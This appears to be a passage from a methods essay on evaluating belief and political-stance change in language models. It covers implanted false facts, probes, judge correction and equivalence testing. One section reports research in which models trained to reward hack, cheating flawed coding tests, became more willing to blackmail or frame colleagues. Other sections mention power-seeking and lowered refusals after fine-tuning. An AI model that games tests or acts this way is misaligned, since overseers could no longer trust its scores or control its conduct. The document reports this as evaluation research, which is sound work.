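Slocum and colleagues tested in three ways whether a false claim carries over to related tasks and questions. They gave the model a task in which the claim mattered, such as writing code for a smart oven. They asked about a consequence without mentioning the claim, such as which heat-safety rules a commercial bakery needs. They also asked for Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from guessed quantities. One example is a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer better fitted the false claim or the truth.

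Prompted models and models fine-tuned on synthetic documents both used the implanted claims widely, though they used egregious ones less. The implanted inverse cube law affected one model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Mechanistic editing mostly failed these tests.

A changed answer can also fail to carry over to its consequences because the model reasons poorly. A model that can't work out that hotter ovens wear out sooner will give the same maintenance budget whatever temperature it thinks is normal. In this experiment, weak reasoning can't explain the failure of mechanistic editing, because the same Llama model did draw the consequences when prompted. Someone comparing two releases can run a similar check by stating the claim in the question. If the model still doesn't draw the consequence, the question is too hard to test its view.

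Carry-over can also mislead in the other direction, because training on many documents about one subject makes a model mention that subject more. Without the tag and the web pages, the fine-tuned models often brought up the implanted subject when answering distantly related questions. When the researchers told the models they had recently been trained on something false and asked what it was, the models sometimes named the implanted subject. They named it about as often when told the training had been on something true, so they were naming a subject that had become prominent and had not recognised a falsehood. A new release might likewise mention immigration more often without having changed its position, so the judge should score which position an answer relies on and ignore how often the subject comes up.

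The best evidence for using indirect tests comes from an experiment on the training documents. The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many distinct prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of a single description. Greater variety had little effect on answers to direct questions but greatly improved performance on the indirect tests. Two models can therefore get the same score on a direct question even though one generalizes much further from the claim.

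#### Carry-over into later training

A view might also affect what a model learns next. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this with reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Earlier research had found that models that learn to reward hack can become misaligned in other ways, such as helping malicious users, and that a training prompt describing the hacking as acceptable can prevent the wider misalignment.

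Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection from an implanted belief. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. On tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues, the model seemed to have adopted the belief. It spoke well of reward hacking when asked directly, applied the idea in related tasks and kept to it in debates. It also rated examples of its own hacking more favourably than the original model did.

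The researchers then trained the model by trial and error on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which rewarded cheating, and scored it for misalignment, partly on whether it would blackmail someone or frame a colleague. The four runs that started from the model with the implanted belief scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents. The implanted belief apparently made the misalignment worse, whereas using the prompt during the same kind of training prevented most of it.

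In a second experiment, about 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After a model trained on these documents learned to hack, it justified its ethical choices by their consequences much more often. Learning to hack without the documents did not cause this increase. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can create a new association that steers later training, but do not easily override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that a model probably picks up in pre-training.

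A genuine view might fail this demanding test, because training adjusts the weights according to which outputs earn a reward, and that adjustment need not depend on what the model would say about reward hacking. The second experiment weakens this objection, because its documents did affect what the training produced. However, the two sets of documents differed in content as well as novelty, since one described what reward hackers are like and the other said that hacking is acceptable. The study also used only one model and one set of problems. The documents had raised misalignment in the blackmail scenario before any hacking, though the gap between the two groups remained when the researchers left that scenario out.

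The result is therefore better evidence about the tests than about the belief. A model can pass direct, indirect and adversarial tests and still respond to further training in a way nobody would have predicted from those tests. An evaluator who finds a stable new view in one checkpoint should not assume it will influence the next one as expected.

### Keeping a claim under challenge

Prompting and synthetic documents gave similar results on tasks, but very different ones when Slocum and colleagues challenged the claims in three ways. They used a system prompt to tell the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also showed the model a text that relied on the claim and asked what was wrong with the text. Finally, they had the model debate Claude 4 Sonnet, which argued against the claim over four turns.

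Prompted models often gave up the implanted claims, while models fine-tuned on synthetic documents usually kept them, except for some egregious ones. One claim was that Kansas voters had narrowly passed an amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022, though they had rejected it. When asked for criticism, the prompted model replied that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment. The fine-tuned model objected to a minor detail of the resulting abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed.

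Extra reasoning rarely led a model to abandon an implanted claim. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one transcript, it acknowledged that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F.

The gravity example shows that a claim can pass one test and fail another in the same model, and a single score for belief would not reflect this difference. The fine-tuned model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticize a text stating the law, it correctly identified the law as false.

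The prompted models seem to be obeying instructions throughout. They used the claim because the system prompt presented it as true, and dropped it when a later message challenged it. Slocum and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned models were also just playing along. They told the original model to pretend that a claim was true, and it did well on direct questions but much worse when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. They then created situations in which acting on the claim would cause real harm. For subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff, the pretending model abandoned the claim far more often than the fine-tuned one did. This is good evidence against simple role-play, at least for the more plausible claims.

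#### When giving way shows only compliance

A model may abandon a claim because its view is shallow or because it defers to whoever spoke last. Slocum and colleagues found strong signs of deference. When a simulated web search gave fine-tuned models a detailed account contradicting the implanted claim, their support for the claim fell sharply. But when the search returned a detailed account supporting the false claim, the original model often accepted it, although it had learned the truth in pre-training. The two effects were about the same size for most grades of fact.

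A challenge therefore needs a baseline from claims the model already knew. Suppose an implanted claim survives a challenge 60% of the time, and true facts of similar familiarity survive the same challenge 65% of the time. The implanted claim is nearly as robust as ordinary knowledge, and most of its 40% failure rate reflects how the model handles disagreement. If the true facts survive 95% of the time, the implanted claim is much weaker than ordinary knowledge. Nikeghbal and colleagues found that models give up correct answers under challenge, which is another reason to include a baseline.

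The baseline matters even more when an evaluator compares two releases. A developer may train a newer version to defer less to users, and that version will keep all its positions more often when challenged, whether or not any of them has changed. The evaluator should compare the change in how often the model keeps its position on immigration with the same change on questions where no shift in view is likely.

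#### Answers that drop out of the count

Slocum and colleagues discarded answers that the judge couldn't clearly match to one claim. As with refusals, discarding these answers can create an apparent change of view if fine-tuning makes answers supporting one claim unclear more often than answers supporting the other.

On open-ended questions about events after the knowledge cutoff, the original model refused about 50% of the time, saying that the event was too recent, while the fine-tuned model refused about 20% of the time. The published scores leave out refusals, so they compare about 50% of the original model's responses with about 80% of the fine-tuned model's. The training probably made the model treat these events as something it knows about, and the scores don't measure that effect.

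In an invented example, 80% of the original model's remaining answers and 95% of the fine-tuned model's fit the false claim, a difference of 15 points. As shares of all answers, the figures are 40% and 76%, a difference of 36 points. The worst-case bounds on the change are a fall of 14 points and a rise of 56 points.

For this grade, answers that fit the false claim are also weak evidence of belief. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and the false claim was often that the event had not happened. A model that knew nothing about the event would probably guess the same, which is why the original model already scored highly.

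#### Answers that name their source

A model can also act on a claim while saying where it came from, as in "according to the information provided, cakes bake at 450°F". Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, count such answers as failures. They wanted to train a single model to treat any claim in a labelled part of its system prompt as its own knowledge. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact in that part of the prompt before each document, and then tested the model on new facts.

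Their "belief rate" is the share of answers that act on the claim without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, it was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The original model scored so low largely because it nearly always named the prompt as its source when it went along with a claim. Counting this against belief is reasonable, since a person who says "according to this leaflet" has not endorsed the leaflet. But the belief rate can therefore rise through a change in answer format alone, if the model gives the same advice and stops naming the source.

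The researchers then added a round of training that rewarded the model for acting on the claim without citing the prompt. The belief rate rose further, and on some tests it matched the rate for models fine-tuned on synthetic documents about one fact. But a model can earn this reward by leaving out the phrase that cites the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that training on the measure makes it harder to trust.

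In their challenge tests, the extra training made the model keep the claim more often when a user pushed back twice, but slightly less often when a question presupposed the truth. Models fine-tuned on one fact kept it more often in both tests. The extra training therefore probably changed how the model talks about its sources more than how firmly it holds the claim.

### Political stances under argument

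Opinion questions usually have no true answer that a challenge could lead the model back to, so the evaluator has to argue for both sides. *PReSS* (Kabir, Esterling and Dong, 2025) tested 12 models on 19 economic statements from the Political Compass Test. The models responded to each statement alone, then to the statement with a supporting argument, and then to its negation with an argument for the negation. They answered in their own words, and a classifier coded each answer as agreement or disagreement with the original statement. A stance counts as stable if it stays on the same side throughout.

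| Stance | Left-leaning models | Right-leaning models |
|---|---|---|
| Stable left | 37.5% | 13.2% |
| Unstable left | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Stable right | 10.5% | 44.7% |
| Unstable right | 17.1% | 21.1% |

The left-leaning models changed sides on 52% of model-topic pairs. In the paper's formula, "left" and "right" refer to the answer before any argument, but a table in the paper describes an unstable right stance as one that shifts towards the right.

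Kabir and colleagues made the right-leaning models by fine-tuning left-leaning ones on about 2,000 right-leaning preference examples, so they could see which stances had changed. Unstable left stances became stable right ones about 58% of the time. They report that stable left stances made this change much less often, but give no figure. In the three models with detailed results, stances on 1, 6 and 2 of the 19 topics went from stable on one side to stable on the other.

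The paper describes the model with one such reversal as "stability-faithful" on 84% of topics. That category includes topics that went from unstable left to stable right, so fewer than 84% of the model's stances may have stayed the same. On topics that moved this way, the model gained a firm position it lacked before, which is an important change for anyone comparing two versions.

The categories can also reveal changes that a direct question misses. If a model supports higher taxes before and after an update, but only the newer version keeps that position after a counterargument, its position has become firmer even though its first answer is the same. But a move from unstable left to unstable right may mean little, because a single argument was enough to change the older version's answer.

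The main weakness is that the classifier has only two labels. It must count an answer that lists both sides as agreement or disagreement, so a change in how a model hedges could make a stable stance appear unstable. A greater tendency to agree could have the same effect.

Kabir and colleagues offer some evidence that instability is more than compliance with arguments. They sampled 20 answers to each statement without any argument and measured semantic entropy, which is higher when the answers spread over more distinct meanings. Semantic entropy predicted which stances were unstable with an accuracy of up to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It should not predict instability so well if models changed sides only because they defer to arguments, but it would if weak leanings caused both the varied answers and the changes of side.

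### Reading a claim from a model's activations

Behavioural tests can't fully distinguish a model that treats a claim as true from one that has learned to act as if it does. Researchers therefore also look at a model's activations, the thousands of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. A probe is a simple classifier used to predict a property from these numbers.

To train a truth probe, a researcher collects statements whose truth is known, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain". The model processes each statement, and the researcher records the activations **a** at the last token of one layer. Logistic regression then finds a list of weights **w** and a constant *b* that make

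*p* = 1/(1 + e^−*z*), where *z* = **w**·**a** + *b*,

close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The product **w**·**a** multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, so **w** defines a direction, and *z* measures how far along it a statement lies. For a before-and-after comparison, the researcher runs the statement of interest through both versions of the model and compares the two values of *p*.

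Slocum and colleagues trained their probes on layer 35 of the edited models, using 200 questions with true or false answers. They first confirmed that the probes worked on other collections of true and false statements. They then gave the probe two versions of each test statement, one with the true fact and one with the implanted claim. The implant counted as successful only if the probe classified the implanted version ("450°F") as true *and* the correct version ("350°F") as false, so a probe that classified everything as true would fail.

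Both prompting and synthetic documents passed for most claims, apart from the egregious ones. Prompting's success is a reason for caution about the probe, because the prompted models often gave up the same claims when challenged. The probe may be detecting what is true according to the current text, much as a reader of a novel tracks what is true in the story.

#### A probe trained to find the implants

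A stricter test is whether *any* direction separates implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe to tell true from false on 59 of the 60 facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every fact. The implanted truths are an important control because without them, the probe could succeed by detecting that a fact came from synthetic documents.

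The probe detected most of the falsehoods. It missed all the claims that synthetic documents had implanted about events after the cutoff, and three of the five about events before it. It therefore could not distinguish the most plausible implants from genuine knowledge.

A successful detection does not prove disbelief. The researchers found that the probe relied on features linked to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, so the probe may have learned to recognise a style. Judges of written answers can also confuse style with content.

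#### When fine-tuning changes what the probe measures

A probe trained on the older version of a model can give misleading readings on the newer one. Fine-tuning may shift all the activations along the probe's direction, or shrink the gap between true and false statements. The table shows both problems with invented scores. True statements start at *z* = 2, false ones at −2 and the claim under test at −1. Fine-tuning adds 1.5 to every score in the first case and divides every score by 4 in the second.

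| Statement | *p* before | *p* after a shift | *p* after blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be true | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Known to be false | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Claim under test | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

In both cases, the claim's score stays a quarter of the way from the false statements to the true ones, so nothing specific to this claim has changed, although it appears to have become more credible to the model.

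There is some evidence that implanting false facts makes a model worse at telling real things from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether people, places and things were real or fictional and measured how well their answers separated the two. Models fine-tuned on documents about a single false fact lost much of this ability, while the model trained on many facts with labelled prompts kept most of it. The test used the models' answers instead of a probe, but it shows that training on one falsehood can affect judgments about unrelated subjects.

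Several checks can partly deal with these problems:

- Run known truths and falsehoods through both versions, and report where the claim lies between them. This corrects the two simple distortions in the table, but not one that affects some subjects more than others.
- Train a new probe on the newer version, as Slocum and colleagues did. This helps if the direction has moved. If the new probe is less accurate even on plain facts, the difference between true and false has probably become blurred, and a reading near the middle says little about the claim.
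- Compare the shift with the shifts in two control copies, one fine-tuned on neutral documents and the other on true documents in the same style as the false ones.
- Push the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model's answers change. If they don't, the probe has found something that the model does not use, and Herrmann and Levinstein's fourth condition fails.

Sutradhar and Roger used a different tool, the Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they make the model more likely to produce. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the lens's output while a model gave an answer that relied on a false claim. For models that would have rejected the claim, they supplied an answer written by a model that had accepted it, so that differences in wording could not explain the results.

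The lens strongly surfaced words about falsehood in the original model. In models fine-tuned on documents about one false fact, it surfaced them for other false facts but not for that one. The model trained to accept claims from its prompt treated the new false claims much like true ones. The researchers had fitted the lens only to the original model, so it could have stopped working after fine-tuning. It is reassuring that the lens still picked up other false facts in the models fine-tuned on documents.

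However, the trained models also gave weaker signals than the original model for false statements elsewhere in the system prompt, which suggests that the training dampened the signal more widely. Moreover, a weak signal shows only that the model isn't flagging the claim as false, not that it treats the claim as true.

None of this transfers easily to political views. A truth probe needs statements whose truth is known, and nobody can look up whether "immigration should be reduced" is true. A researcher could train a probe on positions that a model reliably endorses or rejects, but the probe might learn to detect popular positions, or left-wing ones. Slocum and colleagues say that their study does not cover value judgments. For opinions, evidence from activations is currently much weaker than evidence from behaviour.

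### How consistent a view has to be

People also fail these tests. A physics student may solve textbook problems with Newton's laws and still expect a heavy ball to fall faster than a light one. A voter may support lower public spending in general but oppose nearly every specific cut. Few would conclude that these people have no beliefs, so it would be odd to demand perfect consistency from a language model.

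The definition of belief depth partly answers this objection, since it compares an implanted claim with the model's genuine knowledge, which also has gaps and contradictions. The same comparison works for opinions. An evaluator can choose a few questions on which the model's position has stayed the same across releases, and measure how well those positions carry over to tasks and hold up against counterarguments. If the model's long-standing support for free elections shows up in 70% of relevant tasks, a new position on immigration that shows up in 65% of comparable tasks is about as well established.

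But human inconsistency doesn't excuse every failure. The student's mistakes follow a pattern, and someone who knows it can predict when the student will rely on Newton and when on intuition. The model with the inverse cube law was similarly predictable, since it used the law in calculations and rejected it when asked for criticism. By Dennett's standard, describing that pattern is more informative than deciding whether the model "really" believes the law. If an update to a chatbot leaves it favouring lower immigration in essays but not in tasks, the evaluator should report that difference, because it determines which users will encounter the new position.

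## A before-and-after comparison worked through with numbers

In this invented example, a developer asks an old and a new version of a chatbot the same 200 open-ended policy questions about immigration, putting each question to each version ten times. In every question, support means support for a restriction. The judge finds support in 960 of the old version's 2,000 answers (48%) and in 720 of the new version's (36%), so measured support fell by 12 percentage points. Before collecting any answers, the evaluator wrote down that a change of view smaller than 5 points would not justify retraining the model. The last test in the sequence uses this 5-point threshold.

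### Noise between runs of the same version

A model that samples its answers rarely gets the same score twice. The evaluator therefore runs the old version again and finds support in 976 answers, or 48.8%. The two runs differ by 0.8 points, but a single repeat gives only a rough idea of the noise.

The ten answers to each question give a better estimate. If a model supports a restriction in a share *p* of its answers to a question, the variance of one answer is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 when the answers all agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. Suppose this averages 0.12 over the 200 questions for both versions. The standard error of the difference between two runs is then

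√(0.12/2,000 + 0.12/2,000) = 0.011, or 1.1 points

and about 95% of repeats would differ by less than 2.1 points. The gain from using the separate questions can be very large. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that an estimate of the noise based only on the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of one based on the spread within each question.

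In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) ran this kind of check on two small open models in 40 combinations of training and settings. Two samples from the same combination typically differed by about 3 points on a set of 180 prompts. The same unmodified model also differed by up to about 3 points between servers, so if the old and new versions run on different servers, the repeat run should also use a different server from the first run.

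Lowering the temperature would make repeat runs agree more closely, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it. Suppose the probability of support is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, which gives a variance between questions of 1/12. A temperature of zero removes the noise within each question, but it also turns every probability below one half into 0 and every one above it into 1, which triples the variance between questions to 1/4.

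The 12-point fall is about eleven times the standard error between runs, so random sampling of answers cannot explain it.

### Why the question is the unit

Repeat runs use the same 200 questions, so they can't show how much the result depends on the choice of questions. To estimate that, the evaluator has to treat each question as the unit of analysis. Ten answers to one question about visas for seasonal workers mostly repeat one another and reveal little about the model's views on deportation, so 2,000 answers from ten runs contain much less information than answers to 2,000 separate questions would.

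The evaluator first averages the ten answers to each question, then subtracts the old version's average from the new version's. This gives one difference, *d*, for each of the *n* = 200 questions. The standard error of the average difference is

SE = √( Σ(*d* − average *d*)² / (*n*(*n* − 1)) )

Subtracting the old version's result from the new version's on each question is called pairing by question. Because each question's ten answers enter as one number, it also clusters the standard error by question. Pairing reduces the standard error because a restriction that the old version usually supports is likely to get more support from the new one too, and subtraction removes this shared variation. If the differences have a variance of 0.08 across the 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.08/200) = 0.02.

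| Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|
| All answers treated as independent | 1.5 points | 9.0 to 15.0 |
| Averages by question, not paired | 3.6 points | 4.9 to 19.1 |
| Differences by question, paired | 2.0 points | 8.1 to 15.9 |

The first row overstates the certainty of the result, and the second doesn't account for both versions having answered the same questions. *RefusalBench* (2026) shows how much it can matter whether the unit is the trial or the prompt. It gave 141 biology prompts to successive versions of Claude Opus, five times each. Answers from versions 4.6 and 4.7 differed in 112 matched trials, but nearly all of those differences could have come from 23 prompts that the newer version had begun to refuse. Treating the 112 differences as independent makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

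Sampling more answers per question can remove only part of the standard error. Sampling accounts for 0.12/10 + 0.12/10 = 0.024 of the 0.08 variance, and real differences between questions account for the other 0.056. The standard error would be 3.8 points with one answer per question and 1.7 with unlimited answers. Doubling the number of questions to 400, with ten answers each, would bring it down to 1.4.

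If several questions are rewordings of one another, the group becomes the unit of analysis. Kaplan's test used six paraphrases of each question about self-interest, and their similarity multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. Miller reports that clustering by passage tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

### Engagement and stance

The evaluator next counts the answers that take a position.

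| | Take a position | Support | Support among answers with a position | Support among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1,600 (80%) | 960 | 60% | 48% |
| New version | 1,440 (72%) | 720 | 50% | 36% |

In the decomposition given earlier, an answer without a position now scores 0, because the headline figure counts only support. Stance contributes 0.76 × (−10) = −7.6 points and engagement contributes 0.55 × (−8) = −4.4 points, so the change in stance accounts for 7.6 points of the 12-point drop.

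Answers that misread the question also belong with those that take no position. Kaplan's judge had assigned these misreadings to one side or the other. When Kaplan set them aside, the main findings held, but three results whose intervals had barely excluded zero now included it.

### Questions that both versions answered

On 150 of the questions, both versions took a position in nine out of ten answers. On the other 50, mostly about border enforcement, the old version took a position in half of its answers and the new version in fewer than a fifth.

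| Questions | Old version: support among positions | New version: support among positions | Contribution to the headline fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 that both usually answered | 756 of 1,350 (56.0%) | 648 of 1,350 (48.0%) | 5.4 points |
| 50 others | 204 of 250 (81.6%) | 72 of 90 (80.0%) | 6.6 points |

The first row has 108 fewer supporting answers, which is 5.4% of 2,000. The second has 132 fewer, almost entirely because the new version declined more often. The previous step attributed 7.6 points to stance because the new version stopped answering questions on which the old version had usually favoured restrictions. Losing those answers lowered average support even though the remaining answers to the same questions hardly changed.

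That leaves 5.4 points. Among the answers that take a position, the change on the 150 questions is −8.0 points (standard error 2.4, 95% interval −12.8 to −3.2).

A net change can conceal larger movements in both directions. Judged by the majority of its answers that took a position, the old version supported 84 of the 150 restrictions and the new one supported 72. The drop of 12 could mean that 12 questions went from support to opposition, or that 21 did and 9 went the other way. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 1,707 comparisons between a language model and a compressed copy, which takes less memory to run. The share of test items whose result changed was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. In 128 of the 145 comparisons with identical scores, the two models got different items right. An evaluator should therefore publish the number of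 questions that changed in each direction, which would be 21 and 9 in the second case above.

### Judge errors

People now label a random sample of 400 answers from each version, drawn from the 1,350 that take a position on the matched questions. They agree with the judge that all of these answers take a position, but sometimes disagree about which side an answer takes.

| | Old version | New version |
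|---|---|---|
| Support, according to people | 240 of 400 | 225 of 400 |
| Sensitivity | 216/240 = 0.90 | 189/225 = 0.84 |
| Specificity | 152/160 = 0.95 | 168/175 = 0.96 |
| Support, according to the judge, in all 1,350 answers | 56% | 48% |
| Corrected support | (0.56 − 0.05)/0.85 = 60% | (0.48 − 0.04)/0.80 = 55% |

The judge misses more supporting answers from the new version than from the old one, perhaps because they contain more caveats. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using each version's own error rates, shrinks the change from −8.0 to −5.0 points. These answers make up 67.5% of all 2,000, so the change accounts for 0.675 × 5.0 = 3.4 points of the headline change. Using the same error rates for both versions would instead have enlarged the change to −9.7 points.

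*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends reporting the difference in Youden's J between the models, with a confidence interval, as a warning sign. Here J falls from 0.85 to 0.80 and the interval for the difference includes zero, so there would have been no warning, even though using shared error rates gives a badly wrong answer.

Kaplan argues that a judge's errors cancel out if they are the same before and after a change, and correctly points out that two samples from the same model show no difference on average. But those samples also share a style, so the check can't show whether the judge's errors stay the same when the style changes.

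The correction also makes the estimate less certain. Its standard error is about 3.9 points, and the 95% interval runs from −12.6 to +2.6 points. (PPI++ gives a change of −4.8 points with a standard error of about 3.2, and its interval includes zero too.)

The interval includes zero, so the change is not statistically significant. The view may still have changed, since the interval also includes a fall of 12 points. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a non-significant result can arise because there is no meaningful difference or because the data are too few or too variable to detect one. Kaplan reports that the smallest change a test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors, which is about 11 points for this step. The test would therefore often miss a change of 8 points.

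### Three question formats

The evaluator puts the same 150 questions to both versions in two formats. One is a forced choice, asked with both option orders and both wordings. The other is a task in which the model chooses which of two campaigns to help. The evaluator doesn't need the judge for either format. The average gives each format equal weight. The evaluator estimates its standard error by resampling. A program repeatedly draws 150 questions at random, with replacement, along with a new sample of human labels, and measures how much the average varies.

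| Format | Change in support | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, corrected | −5.0 | 3.9 | −12.6 to +2.6 |
| Forced choice | −6.0 | 1.9 | −9.7 to −2.3 |
| Task | −1.0 | 2.2 | −5.3 to +3.3 |
| Average | −4.0 | 2.0 | −7.9 to −0.1 |

An average change of −4.0 points is worth 2.7 points of the headline.

Only the forced choices changed significantly, but this doesn't show that the other formats stayed the same. The open-ended answers changed by almost as much and had a wider interval. To claim that two formats behaved differently, the evaluator has to test the difference between them. Researchers often skip this step. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found that only 29% of studies that needed such a test to compare a treatment's effects on males and females ran one.

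Forced choices and tasks differ by 5.0 points. With a standard error of 2.35, which accounts for both formats using the same questions, the 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 9.6 points. The interval excludes zero, which suggests a real difference, but there are three pairs of formats to compare, and each comparison adds a chance of a false positive. A simple correction divides the usual 5% threshold by three, and the difference is then no longer statistically significant. The same problem arises when comparing several releases. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends paired and clustered comparisons to any number of models and recommends correcting for the number of pairs.

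### A control run

The new version's answers are shorter and more cautious than the old version's. To measure the effect of this style alone, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the old version on answers about cooking and gardening written in the new style. This control copy gets the same questions in all three formats, and people label 400 of its open-ended answers so that the developer can calculate a separate judge correction for it.

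| Format | New version minus old | Control copy minus old | New version minus control copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, corrected | −5.0 | −3.0 | −2.0 |
| Forced choice | −6.0 | −4.5 | −1.5 |
| Task | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Average | −4.0 | −2.5 | −1.5 |

The control copy supports fewer restrictions than before when asked about them, but it chooses the same campaigns. This looks more like an answering habit than a change of view, so it is reasonable to subtract the control's shift. The remaining change of −1.5 points corresponds to 1.0 point of the original 12.

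Such controls can change a score substantially. In Kaplan's experiments, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on correct medical advice lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points. An evaluator who can't fine-tune the old version could instead use the crossed design with old and new instructions.

### Testing whether the remaining change is small

The last change, −1.5 points, has a standard error of 2.0 and is not significant. To show that the view stayed nearly the same, the evaluator needs an equivalence test, which asks whether the data rule out every change large enough to matter. The usual method is two one-sided tests. One tries to reject a fall of 5 points or more, and the other a rise of 5 points or more:

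(−1.5 + 5)/2.0 = 1.75  and  (−1.5 − 5)/2.0 = −3.25

At the 5% level, the first statistic has to be above 1.645 and the second below −1.645. Both pass, so the two models are equivalent within the 5-point margin. Checking that the 90% interval, here −4.8 to +1.8, lies entirely inside the margin gives the same result. With a 3-point margin, the first statistic would be 0.75, which is too low to pass.

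*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) sets out four possible results, because significance and equivalence are tested separately. Three of them have already appeared in the invented example.

| Change | Different from zero? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|
| −5.0 (open-ended only) | Not shown | Not shown |
| −4.0 (average of three formats) | Yes | Not shown |
| −1.5 (after the control) | Not shown | Yes |

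The fourth is a change that is both real and too small to matter, such as −2.0 points with a standard error of 0.5.

The result depends on the margin, so the evaluator has to choose it before seeing the data and give a reason. Tests of political stance have no standard range like the one used in drug testing. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) treated eight models as equivalent if they differed by less than 5 points, because the gap between those models and the better group was 30 to 48 points. It also reported results for margins of 3 and 7. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for a margin use the smallest effect their study has enough data to detect. This is practical, but it means a smaller study gets a wider margin, which seems wrong for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

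To have an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test when the true change is zero, an evaluator needs a margin of 2.93 standard errors by Lakens's formula. Singh's similar formula requires only 2.49, but that gives a chance of about 60%, because both one-sided tests have to pass. The invented case passed with a margin of 2.5 standard errors, so its chance of passing was also only about 60% if the true change was zero. An 80% chance would take about 205 matched questions for a margin of 5 points and about 570 for a margin of 3, and the number of human labels would increase in proportion.

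The new version takes a position less often on 50 questions, and nobody yet knows what position it would take on them if it answered. On the other 150, any average change in stance beyond the effect of the new style is probably smaller than 5 points, although the stance on individual questions may have changed more.

A finding of equivalence also applies only to the settings tested. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. The questions tested whether the model would take more resources or access than a task needed. With reasoning on, its share of acceptable answers was within 3 points of the share for a control copy trained on correct advice, by the same 90% rule. With reasoning off, it scored 30 points below the control.

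### From patterns to the next test

Few comparisons will give a result this clear. The table lists five common patterns, the possible explanations for each, and a test that would help distinguish between those explanations.

| Pattern | Explanations still open | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Only engagement moved | The model declines more or less often with the same view, or its view changed on the questions it now declines | Forced choices and tasks on the questions where engagement changed |
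| Only one format moved | A habit specific to that format, or a small change of view that the others are too noisy to show | A direct test of the difference between formats, then more questions in the formats that seemed still |
| All formats moved but no consequence followed | A new way of talking about the topic, or consequences that the model can't work out | The same indirect questions with the position stated in the prompt |
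| All moved together | A change of view, or a distortion that every format shares, such as recognising a test | Requests that resemble ordinary use, with the new style trained into a control copy |
| Formats moved in opposite directions | Separate habits in each format, a different reading of the question, or no stable view | Several paraphrases within each format, with written reasons |

In the last row, if the answers to all paraphrases of the forced choice move one way and the answers to all paraphrases of the open-ended question move the other, the model probably has a separate habit for each format. If the direction changes from one paraphrase to the next, the model probably has no stable view on the question.

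Kaplan's result resembles the second row, except that it compares reasoning on and off instead of two formats. Follow-up tests suggested that training had really changed the model, but that reasoning kept the change out of its answers. The gap from the control was 5 points with 256 tokens of reasoning and 21 points with none, and a measure of power-seeking in the model's activations had shifted 71% as far as it did after entirely harmful training. So the setting in which a model appears unchanged is not always the better guide to what training did.

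### What to publish, and what to save first

Readers can check a comparison like this only if they have the material behind it. Singh looked at 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None stated a numerical margin in advance, and none released the item-by-item results for the tasks behind the claim. A report on a change of stance should include:

- Every raw answer, with the full prompt, the sampling and reasoning settings, the date and the exact model version. The repeat runs and control runs belong here too.
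- Counts of refusals and other answers without a position, by version and by question. In the invented case these rose from 400 to 560, and all of the increase came from 50 questions.
- The judge's name, version and complete prompt, along with any program that extracts answers. In one of Singh's tests, changing only the extraction rule raised a model's score on mathematics problems from 23% to 57%.
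- The human-labelled samples from each version, with the judge's label beside each human one, and an explanation of how the evaluator drew them.
- The equivalence margin, the reason for it and the date on which the evaluator chose it.

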